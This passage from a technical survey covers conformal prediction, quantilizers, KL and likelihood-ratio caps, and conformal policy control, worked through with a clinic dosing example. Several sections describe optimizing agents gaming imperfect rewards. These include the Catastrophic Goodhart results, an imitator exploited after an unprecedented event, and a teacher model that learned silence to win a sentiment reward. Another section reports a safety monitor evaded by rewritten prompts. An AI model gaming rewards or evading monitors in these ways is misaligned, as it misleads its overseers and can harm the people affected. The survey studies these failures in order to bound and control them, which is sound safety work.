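The VC dimension determines how close a family is to that extreme. When it is far below δn/(log n)², the ranges are close to the best of their type. They are also close to the shortest possible valid ranges if the noise has the same symmetric, single-peaked shape for everyone and the model learns the true averages. The general lower bound applies in full once the family can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 patient profiles. That threshold is for guarantees that must hold for all exchangeable data; if they need to hold only for independent draws, the proof requires a dimension far above n².

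The gap between these two results is wide. Suppose a neural network summarizes each patient in 4,096 numbers, and the program may select any group whose weighted sum of those numbers exceeds a threshold. The VC dimension is then 4,097. With up to 2,047 calibration patients, only the trivial bound is available. To protect every such group that makes up at least 1% of patients, the other result requires δn/(log n)² to be far above 4,097. Leaving constants aside, it reaches 4,097 at about 145 million patients. For sample sizes in between, these theorems don't settle how wide the sets have to be.

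A selection rule may favour some inputs in a group over others. A non-negative function f(x) can again describe how strongly the rule favours each input. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) describes a method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for every rule whose f is a weighted sum of d chosen functions. A finite list of groups is the special case in which each chosen function equals 1 inside one group and 0 outside it.

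This is useful for best-of-N search. If u is the share of the population that a patient outscores, the search is N × uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely to select that patient as a single random draw would be. This factor is a constant times a power of u, so the ten functions 1, u, u², …, u⁹ cover every search among up to ten candidates. The clinic can estimate u from a large register without knowing any outcomes, but it must fix the score beforehand because u depends on the score used to rank patients.

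For richer classes, such as all sufficiently smooth functions, Gibbs and colleagues bound how far coverage can fall short rather than guaranteeing the full level. Lee and Ren instead control the overall size of the miscoverage across a broad class of weightings, so that it is small for most of them. That is reassuring when the weighting isn't chosen in any particular way, but an optimizer could settle on one of the exceptions.

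If a program's possible selection rules are too varied to list, the clinic can't guarantee coverage for all of them in advance and still get useful prediction sets. It can instead wait until the program has settled on a rule and apply Jin and Ren's swap to that rule, however strange it is, as long as the clinic has access to it. If the program then changes its choice after using the resulting prediction sets, the clinic has to treat the search, the sets and the second choice as one larger rule, and rerun all of it for every swap. AC-RAC resolves a loop of this kind for one decision rule and a finite list of actions. But if an agent keeps revising its plans and its earlier actions affect which cases it meets later, nobody can rerun its history with one patient exchanged for another.

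## The view that the optimizer's freedom should be limited

Nobody has to rerun an agent's history if its designers know how likely it was to take each action. They can't predict how the world will respond to a new action, but they can compute how far the agent's behaviour departs from a reference policy and cap that departure before the agent acts. The clinic then needs doctors whose treatment of patients has gone acceptably so far, and a limit on how much more often than those doctors the program may take any action. It doesn't need a theory of how the drug works or a list of the rules the program might follow.

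### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple limit of this kind, the q-quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It ranks actions by predicted reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions people usually take.

Suppose that, for one type of patient, doctors have given the usual dose 90% of the time, a high dose 9.9% of the time and a very high dose 0.1% of the time. The very high dose is harmful, but the clinic's model predicts the largest benefit from it and the smallest from the usual dose. A program that maximizes predicted benefit gives everyone the very high dose. Ranked by predicted benefit, the top tenth of the doctors' choices consists of the very high dose (0.1%) and the high dose (9.9%). A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from that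 tenth, so it gives the very high dose to 1% of these patients and the high dose to the rest.

A q-quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's. This holds for any non-negative measure of harm, including ones nobody has thought of. In the example, harm rises from 0.1% to 1%, exactly the factor of 10 that the cap allows.

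*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why no other strategy with the same cap on how much it multiplies an action's probability offers a better guarantee than the quantilizer. Suppose an action's true value is its predicted reward minus a hidden loss that averages k under the trusted distribution. In the worst case, all of this loss falls on the action whose probability the strategy multiplied most. If that action became 1/q times as likely, the strategy's average loss is k/q. Every strategy whose largest multiplication is 1/q has this same worst-case loss, and the quantilizer has the highest predicted reward among them.

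The argument depends on the reward function omitting costs but not large benefits. If it can omit both, the usual dose might have a large unrecorded benefit that offsets a large unrecorded harm from the high dose. The doctors' average would look fine, but a quantilizer would drop the usual dose and keep the high one. Carey proves that quantilizers have no guarantee when the omitted costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large.

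Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. A hopping robot, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling. On all three tasks, the quantilizers outperformed agents trained to maximize the stated reward, which did badly at the real task. But plain imitation of the human demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers on two tasks, including video pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The quantilizers clearly succeeded only on the hopping robot task, with q = 0.01.

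MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One problem is that the cap compounds. If each decision can become up to 10 times as likely, a sequence of ten decisions can become up to 10 billion times as likely. A quantilizer could instead apply a single cap to whole plans, but it would need a trusted distribution over plans.

Choosing q is also hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the acceptable level of risk to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the example, predicted benefit rises as q falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while the share of patients who get the harmful dose rises from 1% to 100%. The same work points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI answers that handing decisions to a maximizer is itself an action, which a quantilizer will avoid if it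 is rare enough under the trusted distribution.

### Reweighting the records for a known change of behaviour

The 1/q bound is for the worst case of where the harm lies. Records from the reference policy contain some information about where it does lie, and reweighted conformal prediction uses them to build prediction sets for the new policy.

The method handles covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input doesn't. It gives each case the weight w(x), as it did for a selection rule announced in advance. If the n calibration cases and the new case are pooled without labels, each is equally likely to be the new one when there is no shift. After a shift, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ), so the method replaces the ordinary quantile of the errors with a weighted one.

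In the first example, the nine calibration errors ran from 0.5 to 13 mmHg, and an 80% range extended 8 mmHg on either side of the forecast. Suppose the patients with the three largest errors (6, 8 and 13 mmHg) are smokers, and the new rule makes smokers twice as likely relative to everyone else. If the new patient also smokes, the total weight is 6 + (3 × 2) + 2 = 14, and 80% of that is 11.2. The weights of the errors up to 8 mmHg total only 10, so the range has to extend to 13 mmHg.

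This proof requires the new distribution to be independent of the calibration data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) drop that requirement in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Their example is a protein engineer who fits a model to measured proteins, then uses an algorithm to propose new ones that the model scores highly. They call this feedback covariate shift, because the training data determine which proteins the engineer tests next, while the relationship between a protein and its performance stays the same.

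The weight of protein i now depends on how likely the algorithm would have been to propose it after learning from the other proteins, including the new one. To compute this probability, the engineer sets protein i aside, adds the new protein with a guessed measurement and refits the model. She does this for every protein and every guess, and keeps the guesses that fit. Coverage is then at least 1 − α for any regression model and any design algorithm that ignores the order of the data, provided the algorithm proposes designs at random with known probabilities and proposes only designs that could have appeared in the training data.

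An agent that runs many experiments learns from its own earlier choices as well. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction extends, in theory, to any joint distribution with a density f. Given an unordered collection of n + 1 cases, the probability that case i came last is

(sum of f over the orderings that end with case i) ÷ (sum of f over all orderings).

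If the cases are exchangeable, every ordering has the same density and this is 1/(n + 1). In general, the formula is impractical because it requires knowing f, and even ten records and one new case have about 40 million orderings.

The formula becomes much simpler when the agent's choices are the only source of change. The density f is then the product of the probabilities that the agent chose each input, given what it had seen, and the probabilities of each outcome, given its input. The outcome probabilities are unknown, but their product is the same in every ordering, so they cancel. Only the agent's choice probabilities remain, and its designers can compute those, so the approach needs no model of the world. The computation still grows quickly, since 1,000 initial records followed by three choices give about a billion arrangements. In simulated protein design and active learning, the resulting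 methods kept their coverage where leading alternatives lost it.

### Why prediction sets can't pick the policy

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using their prediction sets to choose a design algorithm with high predictions and little uncertainty. But Prinster and colleagues point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that choosing an algorithm this way voids the coverage guarantee, which holds for each fixed algorithm. Like the analyst who chose between two models, an engineer who picks the narrowest sets favours those that are too narrow by luck.

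Treating the optimizer's choice as part of a larger design algorithm and reweighting for it is circular, because the prediction sets depend on the weights, the weights depend on the choice, and the choice depends on the sets. According to Prinster and colleagues, a 2023 attempt to constrain an optimizer with prediction sets ran into a similar problem.

### Conformal policy control

Conformal policy control turns the procedure around. The user states a tolerable risk α, and the method searches for the boldest policy that the records can support. It needs a reference policy π₀ with risk of at most α, and an optimized policy π that developers may have trained in any way. For a cap β, the constrained policy is

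π_β(a) ∝ min(π(a), β × π₀(a)).

The method caps each optimized probability at β times the reference probability, then rescales the results to sum to one. The constrained policy this produces matches the reference policy when β is low enough and the optimized policy when β is high enough. The agent can sample from it without computing the scaling factor, by drawing actions from either the reference or the optimized policy and rejecting some of them at random.

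Suppose the optimized program gives the usual dose 5% of the time, the high dose 5% of the time and the very high dose 90% of the time.

| Cap (β) | Usual dose | High dose | Very high dose (harmful) | Actual increase in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/18 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | none |
| 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 10 times |
| 10 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9.1% | 91 times |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 500 times |
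| 900 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 900 times |

Clipping with a cap of β = 1 makes the harmful dose almost ten times as likely as under the reference policy, because the clipped probabilities are rescaled. They are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.001, which add up to 0.101, and rescaling divides each by that sum. The 0.1-quantilizer, whose cap of 10 applies to the final probabilities, gave the harmful dose to 1% of patients, compared with 9% for clipping at β = 10. Rescaling matters most when the two policies overlap little. If the program instead redistributed the probability removed by clipping according to the reference policy, harm would be about 0.2% at β = 1 and 1.1% at β = 10.

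β alone doesn't limit risk in an obvious way, so someone who set it by intuition could be wrong by a large factor. The method avoids this by choosing β from data, using the rescaled policy.

1. Collect records under the reference policy, each with a loss between 0 and B. (B now stands for the largest possible loss.)
2. Starting from the lowest β on a grid, weight each record by its action's likelihood ratio under the constrained policy.
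3. Add an imaginary record with the largest possible loss and the largest weight that any action could have.
4. Compute the weighted average loss. If it is at most α, move on to the next β. Otherwise stop, and use the last β that passed.

Suppose the clinic tolerates harm to 5% of patients and has 1,000 records, and expects one of them to be for a patient on the very high dose. If there is exactly one, the search stops at a β of about 2.6, and the program gives that dose to about 2.6% of patients. There is a 37% chance that the records include no such patient and so don't show that the dose is harmful. Even then, the imaginary record stops the search at a β of about 5.3, and the program gives the harmful dose to 5.0% of patients. Averaged over possible sets of records, the program gives it to about 3.2% of patients.

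Ordinary conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other losses, assumes that turning the dial towards caution never increases the loss. Widening a prediction set can't cause more miscoverage, but lowering β could shift probability towards a worse action. Prinster and colleagues replace the assumption with a requirement that the policy change smoothly with β, which clipping guarantees by construction. They prove that

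expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε limits the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration record replaces another. If α = 0.05, B = 1 and a replacement changes β by 1%, expected loss is below 6%.

In the clinic example, this requires about 100,000 records, around 100 of them harmful. With 1,000 records and only one harmful, replacing that record with a harmless one doubles β. Since the definition of ε allows any choice of record, ε is then about 1 and the bound is 100%. Harm in the example stays at or below 5%, but this theorem doesn't prove it. Its bound is weakest when harm is so rare that one record can decide the result.

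### Three experiments

One of the three main experiments tested the underlying risk-control method without constraining a policy. Prinster and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. From the separate claims in each answer, they dropped those below a confidence threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this loss, because it may remove a true claim and leave a false one. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the share of false claims at or below every target. It retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

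The second experiment used active learning, in which a program chooses its own training data. On three datasets, about robot arms, aerofoil noise and the use of healthcare, the program favoured the records its model was most uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues defined an artificial constraint that was likely to rule out unusual records, which such a program tends to choose. With a tolerance of 20%, policy control kept violations at the target while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without control.

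The third came closest to an optimizer that searches for new designs. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a synthetic test function modeled on problems in biological sequence design. Many sequences are infeasible, and evaluating those is wasted effort. The researchers first trained the model on improvements that a genetic algorithm had found, then repeatedly sampled from it and trained it on the results. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Policy control kept it near the chosen level while the designs continued to improve.

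Moderate control also led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations, but this happened at tolerances above 60%. An infeasible sequence wastes one evaluation and hurts nobody, so the result is weak evidence about whether control would improve performance at the tolerances a clinic could accept.

### What the cap assumes and what it costs

Prinster and colleagues argue that requiring a safe starting policy is less demanding than it sounds. The policy can be a previous deployment or a simple default, as long as its risk is at most α, and users who know little about it can set α high. But the guarantee can be no stricter than the risk level they can establish for that policy. A developer who doesn't know how often the current system causes severe harm has no basis for setting a strict α.

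The distribution of contexts must also remain stable, so a doctor who moves from the city clinic to the nursing home may have to recalibrate. Even if the doctor stays at the clinic, the guarantee covers risk averaged over patients and calibration data, which may not be enough for a decision about one patient.

Clipping also requires knowing the agent's action probabilities. A language model can compute the probability of each answer it gives, but if a program runs a complicated search and returns only the best design, there may be no probabilities to clip. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratios in such cases, though this introduces an error that the theorem doesn't cover.

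Even with known probabilities, calculating exact weights takes too much computation after many rounds. The practical version treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples. The theorem assumes exact weights, and using estimates instead can cause serious errors. Suppose the clinic's 1,000 records contain no patient on the very high dose. If the clinic looks for the largest weight only among those records, it misses the one action with an enormous weight. Every β then passes, and the program gives the harmful dose to 90% of patients. Samples from the optimized policy would prevent this, since that policy chooses the dose 90% of the time.

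The cap also blocks good actions that the reference policy has hardly ever tried, because it can't distinguish them from harmful ones. Suppose the very high dose is harmless and much better than the others. With 1,000 records and a 5% tolerance, the imaginary record still limits the program to giving it to about 5% of patients. The clinic would need about 17,100 records, all harmless, before the program could give it to 90% of patients.

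How much a limit can protect therefore depends largely on how often the reference policy already does something good. If a language model gives an excellent answer one time in five, a likelihood-ratio limit of 5 is enough to let a program give it every time, and any harm becomes at most five times as common. If the model gives that answer once in a million attempts, the limit would have to be a million, which would protect against almost nothing. A higher limit also weakens protection against errors in a learned reward, because the earlier bound on regret grows in proportion to the limit.

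### Capping the average instead of the ratio

Developers of language models more often limit the KL divergence from a base model, which is the average log ratio. A cap on the ratio also caps the KL divergence, but a small KL divergence still allows very large ratios, as an earlier example showed. With a KL budget of 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), a policy can raise an event's probability from 1 in 22,000 to 1.

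*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can exploit errors in its reward even with a tiny KL divergence if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average predicted reward, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by making extreme errors slightly more common.

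Suppose the error exceeds any t above 1 with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 1,000, which would add about 15 to its average predicted reward at a KL divergence of 0.02. Raising the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000 would also add about 15, but at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. The likelihood ratios are a billion and 10 trillion, so any reasonable ratio cap would rule out both policies. A cap of 10 would keep the average error at or below 3.2, compared with 1.5 under the reference policy.

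In this construction, the policy gets a very high score while its true value hardly changes, because it almost always behaves as it did before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value isn't heavy-tailed, it can't change much when the KL divergence is close to zero. The larger danger is a rare action whose harm is out of proportion to its frequency, since a policy can make that action thousands of times as common while barely increasing the KL divergence.

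A ratio cap limits harm, but it does not guarantee a benefit when errors are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer keeps only the actions whose predicted reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that, as this threshold rises, the average true value of the selected actions falls back to the reference level if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

Optimization works better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. As developers weaken the KL penalty, the best policy's true value grows without limit, provided true value has no upper bound. This result requires independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre answers have any error, so nearly all the answers with extreme scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

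They also examined two reward models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. The best text they found in a search for high scores was so improbable under the base model that producing it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search all possible text, and they warn that future reward functions may have heavier tails.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

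A model of doctors' behaviour may be untrustworthy even if the doctors are trustworthy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a base policy, here called the imitator, that a system learned by predicting what trusted people do. Suppose doctors never give a certain dose, but the imitator assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the records it learned from can't rule it out. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the doctors. A policy that raises the dose's probability to 1 in 100 still satisfies a cap of 10 on the ratio of its probabilities to the imitator's, although the doctors would never give that dose.

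The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis about how the doctors behave, a second one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts whatever behavior maximizes the agent's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, by Δ bits. It therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, and no record from before the event can lower that ratio.

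After the event, the imitator still gives the reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). Switching to that behaviour therefore adds at most Δ bits to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the agent continues it. A cap on the likelihood ratio doesn't solve this either, because the switch has a ratio of at most 2^Δ, about a million at Δ = 20, and any higher cap allows it. More training data help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

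One experiment tested part of the argument by having Mixtral, an open language model, play both teacher and student in a conversation. Training rewarded the teacher when the student's replies had positive sentiment, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. GPT-3.5-Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat version's about 89% of the time and to the 10-nat version's about 85% of the time.

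Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the conversation contained several silences, the base model predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. Longer conversations were affected at least as much, even though the same limit on total KL divergence allowed less per word. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about the total KL divergence, not the amount per token. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, since silence is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its being optimal.

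Despite these problems, KL divergence has an advantage over total variation distance. A limit of 1% on total variation distance would let a policy give a 1% probability to an action that the reference policy never takes, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence rules that out. Conformal policy control avoids one of the difficulties because it measures losses under the reference policy that produced the records, whether or not that policy is a faithful imitation. But those records predate the unprecedented event, and the guarantee assumes that contexts stay the same.

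Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a shortlist of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people, as the Bayesian guardrail did for theories of harm, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is on the shortlist, no action gets a higher probability than the trusted people would give it. A KL limit or ratio cap relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit or cap relative to the people themselves. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

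Under the theory's assumptions, the agent asks for help less often over time, but it may face situations in which the hypotheses disagree so much that no action is permitted without help. The exact method cannot be computed, and nobody has yet found a practical approximation that Cohen and colleagues would trust where a catastrophe is possible.

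## The view that errors should be bounded over the long run

Capping an agent's behaviour relies on old records, and conditions may have changed since. Another approach makes no assumption about how future cases arise. After treating each patient, the clinic checks whether the prediction set contained the outcome and uses the result to adjust the next set. This can bound the share of sets that miss the outcome over a long run of patients, even if an adversary picks every patient and outcome.

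### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced a simple method of this kind in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The method keeps the target α fixed but builds each set at a working level αₜ, which changes from one patient to the next.

1. Build the set for patient t in the usual way, with αₜ in place of α. If αₜ is below 0, report every possible outcome. If it is above 1, report the empty set.
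2. Observe the outcome. Let errₜ be 1 if it fell outside the set and 0 otherwise.
3. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is a small step size.

An error therefore makes the next set more cautious, and a success makes it slightly less so.

The proof takes a few lines. Each update changes αₜ by less than γ. If αₜ is below 0, the set contains everything, so no error can occur and αₜ rises. If αₜ is above 1, the set is empty, so an error is certain and αₜ falls. A working level that starts between 0 and 1 therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When we add up T updates, the intermediate levels cancel:

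final level − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of errors).

Since the final level can't leave its interval, the number of errors can't stray far from αT:

|errors/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

Suppose the clinic wants 1% errors over 10,000 patients, starts at α₁ = 0.01 and uses γ = 0.005, the step size in Gibbs and Candès's experiments. The error rate is then within two percentage points of 1%. The clinic's main concern is too many errors, and the same identity gives a much tighter upper limit of αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ, or 103 errors.

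This argument holds wherever the patients come from. A program could study every past set and search a million people for the one whose set is most likely to be wrong, and the clinic would still make at most 103 errors. A guarantee fixed in advance would need about 20 million calibration patients to cover a search that large. A doctor who moves to a nursing home doesn't need to recalibrate either, because early errors there will widen the later sets.

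Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a target coverage of 90%. From the 12 stocks they examined, they chose four to plot because a fixed level clearly failed on them. The fixed level failed for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's coverage varied no more than one would expect from independent errors at a 10% rate.

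### The price of a tight count

A large γ lets the method react quickly to change but makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow. Some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose patients are independent draws from one population, and a method has exactly 99% coverage for each. The number of errors in 10,000 rounds then has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10, so it exceeds 103 more than a third of the time. Adaptive conformal inference never makes more than 103 errors, so it must sometimes widen its sets merely because of bad luck.

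Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that if the permitted gap between the error rate and α shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can stay within it on every sequence and still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor. A faster rate necessarily makes coverage less accurate from round to round. With a constant γ, the gap shrinks like 1/T, and coverage keeps fluctuating however long the method runs. Shrinking γ over time reduces the fluctuation but loosens the limit on the error count, and it still doesn't achieve the best possible trade-off. Gui and colleagues achieve it by using ordinary split conformal sets and overriding them only when the error count is about to break the limit. For the clinic, such a limit might be 150 errors in 10,000 rounds instead of 103.

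### Multivalid prediction

The trivial method that achieves conditional coverage can be adapted to meet the long-run target too. If the clinic reports every possible outcome for 99 patients and the empty set for the hundredth, and keeps repeating this cycle, exactly 1% of its sets are wrong on any sequence of patients.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe this trick in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* and show that adaptive conformal inference can behave similarly. When they sorted the stock data so that forecast errors grew steadily, the adaptive method reported the whole range of outcomes on most days.

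Their alternative, multivalid prediction, is stricter. Each set contains all outcomes whose score is below some threshold. Coverage must be close to the target among rounds with similar thresholds, and also within every group on a list the clinic draws up, even if the groups overlap. This rules out the trick, because coverage is 100% in the rounds with full sets and zero in those with empty sets.

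For each group and each narrow range of thresholds, the method keeps a running balance of how far coverage is above or below the target. When a patient arrives, it combines the balances of that patient's groups into one balance per range. If coverage is too high in every range, it uses the lowest threshold, and if coverage is too low in every range, it uses the highest. Otherwise, two neighbouring ranges have balances with opposite signs, and the method picks at random between two thresholds, one just on each side of the border between those ranges. The two thresholds nearly always cover the same outcomes, but they count towards different ranges. The method chooses the odds so that the expected effects on the two balances cancel, whether or not the set covers the outcome.

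This works against an adversary who adapts to everything the method has done so far, with one restriction. The adversary can't concentrate the scores on a single value, since no threshold would then give 99% coverage. (Adding a little random noise to the scores is enough to ensure this.)

On the sorted stock data, the thresholds rose as the errors grew, and the intervals had the right widths. In another test, Bastani and colleagues added disturbances that differed across 20 overlapping groups of trading days. Their method kept the right coverage in each group, but adaptive conformal inference didn't.

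The guarantee is weak for rare combinations of group and threshold range. In one version of the method, the gap for a combination that occurs n times in T rounds is of order √(T log(groups × ranges))/n. With 20 groups, 40 ranges and 10,000 rounds, that is 26 percentage points for a combination that occurs 1,000 times, ignoring constants. In another version, the gap shrinks like 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, but its constant grows faster with the number of combinations.

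### Adjusting the action's caution

Prediction sets aren't essential here. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same correction directly to a setting λ that makes an agent's actions more or less aggressive. After each action the agent observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, and updates

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the tolerable average loss and η the step size.

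In the clinic, λ could be the largest dose the program may prescribe, with a loss of 1 if the patient's blood pressure falls dangerously. At ε = 0.01 and η = 0.01, each harmed patient lowers the limit by 0.0099 units, and each unharmed patient raises it by 0.0001.

The proof is again a sum of updates, but it needs a safe setting. There must be some λ_safe such that, if the agent stays at or below it for K rounds, its average loss over those rounds is at most ε on every possible sequence. The average loss after t rounds, for any t from K onwards, is then at most

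ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

If the program starts with a limit of 1 unit and doses up to 0.5 units never harm anyone, it harms at most 100 + 50 + 1 = 151 of 10,000 patients, whatever the model predicts and however the program chooses doses below the limit.

A prediction set always has a safe setting, because the set can include everything, but an action may not have one. Lekeufack and colleagues note that finding a safe setting for an action requires knowledge of the domain, so this version assumes something about the world. For example, the clinic has to know that small doses are safe even for the most fragile patient the program could find.

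They tested the method in simulations. In one, a robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians whose paths came from real video. It crossed faster than a robot that used adaptive conformal inference, at every step size. With a step size near zero, however, it adapted too slowly and collided with people. The test's target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person, which a robot can meet despite an occasional collision.

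### When outcomes are hard to observe

All these methods require the outcome of each case. Sometimes the clinic learns the outcome only if the prediction set contained it, and otherwise learns just that the set was wrong. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, treat each possible threshold as an option in a repeated game against an adaptive adversary. They bound the excess error rate by a remainder plus the learner's average regret, which is how much worse it does than the best fixed threshold. But the remainder, as they define it, includes the excess error rate, so the bound is informative only if that part shrinks. They offer experiments as evidence that it does.

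In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) go further and assume that the learner receives no feedback on whether the sets it issued were right. In each round it either issues a set or requests the true outcome, for instance by passing the case to a human expert. Each request counts as a miss.

Their method pays at random, in a T^(−1/3) share of rounds, and uses the revealed outcomes to estimate how well every threshold would have done. With a target of 90%, a full set earns a reward of 0.9, a narrower set that contains the outcome earns up to 1, and a miss earns nothing. Always issuing full sets would earn 0.9 per round, and no round earns more than 1, so a learner with low regret must cover nearly 90% of outcomes. The expected coverage is at least

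target − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where M is the number of thresholds.

With 32 thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the learner pays about 460 times on average, and coverage could be 22 percentage points below the target. With a million rounds, it pays in 1% of them, and coverage is at most 4.7 points below the target. Guaranteeing 99% coverage would take about 105 million rounds, even with the target set at 100%.

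Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The monitor was trained on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. Coverage stayed above the bound on both kinds of prompt. The prediction sets were slightly larger than those of adaptive conformal inference at similar coverage, but the method had access to only about 5% of the outcomes.

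The theorem assumes an oblivious adversary, who fixes the whole sequence before the first round. The adversary may know the classifier, the algorithm and the target, but can't respond to what the learner does. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a user who rewrites a prompt after seeing how the monitor handled the last one, or an agent whose actions affect which cases come next.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain why regret is a poor measure when the adversary reacts to the learner. Regret compares the learner with a fixed choice on the same sequence of losses, but the adversary would have responded to that choice with a different sequence. They propose policy regret, which uses the losses the fixed choice would have produced, and prove that no learner can keep it low against every adversary. In their proof, one first action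 leads to the maximum loss in every later round, and any other first action leads to none. A learner who takes the bad action has an ordinary regret of zero, because every action then has the same loss. If the adversary remembers only a limited number of recent rounds, a learner can keep policy regret low by repeating each action for many rounds.

Adaptive conformal inference counts actual errors, so its bound holds even against an adversary who reacts. But the clinic can't learn from it whether different decisions would have led to easier cases.

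### Which rounds contain the errors

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the long-run guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. An error rate of 1% over 10,000 rounds permits 100 errors, and all 100 may fall in the most consequential rounds.

The update rule makes this possible even in a single run. Suppose the first 9,900 patients are routine and the model forecasts them all correctly. With γ = 0.005, the working level climbs from 0.01 to 0.505, so the clinic now issues ranges meant for about 50% coverage. If the last 100 patients are the difficult ones, the clinic can get every one of them wrong, and the working level falls back to exactly 0.01. An optimizer that handles easy cases well can therefore make more errors later, in the cases where they do the most damage, and still meet the long-run bound.

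Later methods, which Yang and colleagues summarize, bound the error rate over every stretch of a given length, or of any length. They would prevent 100 errors in a row but would still allow one error in every 100 patients, always on the patient for whom an error matters most.

Multivalid prediction helps if the clinic can recognize high-stakes patients beforehand and list them as a group. But this example has only 100 such patients. For a group that size, even the best possible rate of 1/√n allows a gap of about 10 percentage points, or about ten errors beyond the one that the target permits.

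Defenders of the long-run view can reply that errors needn't count equally. Conformal decision theory works with any bounded loss, so the clinic can weight each error by its stakes. It needs to measure the loss afterwards, but it doesn't need to identify high-stakes patients in advance. Suppose harm to one of the 100 high-stakes patients counts as 1, harm to anyone else counts as 0.01, and the clinic sets ε at 0.001. The total permitted loss over 10,000 rounds is then 10, plus the constant in the bound. With the earlier dose limits and η = 0.01, that constant is 51, so the bound still allows harm to 61 of the 100. Raising η to 0.1 reduces the constant to 6 and the number who could be harmed to 16, but each serious failure then lowers the dose limit by almost 0.1 units, and restoring it takes about 1,000 unharmed patients.

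The reply requires a known upper limit on losses. If the worst possible loss is a million times a routine one, the clinic must scale the worst loss to 1 and count each routine loss as a millionth. The constant of 6 then allows six worst-case losses, which is too many if even one would be irreversible.

Losses must also become known in time. If the clinic learns each outcome only after treating another 90 patients, adaptive conformal inference can make up to 90 more errors before its first correction takes effect. This delay raises the limit in the earlier example from 103 errors to 193.

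## How readily search finds the inputs where coverage fails

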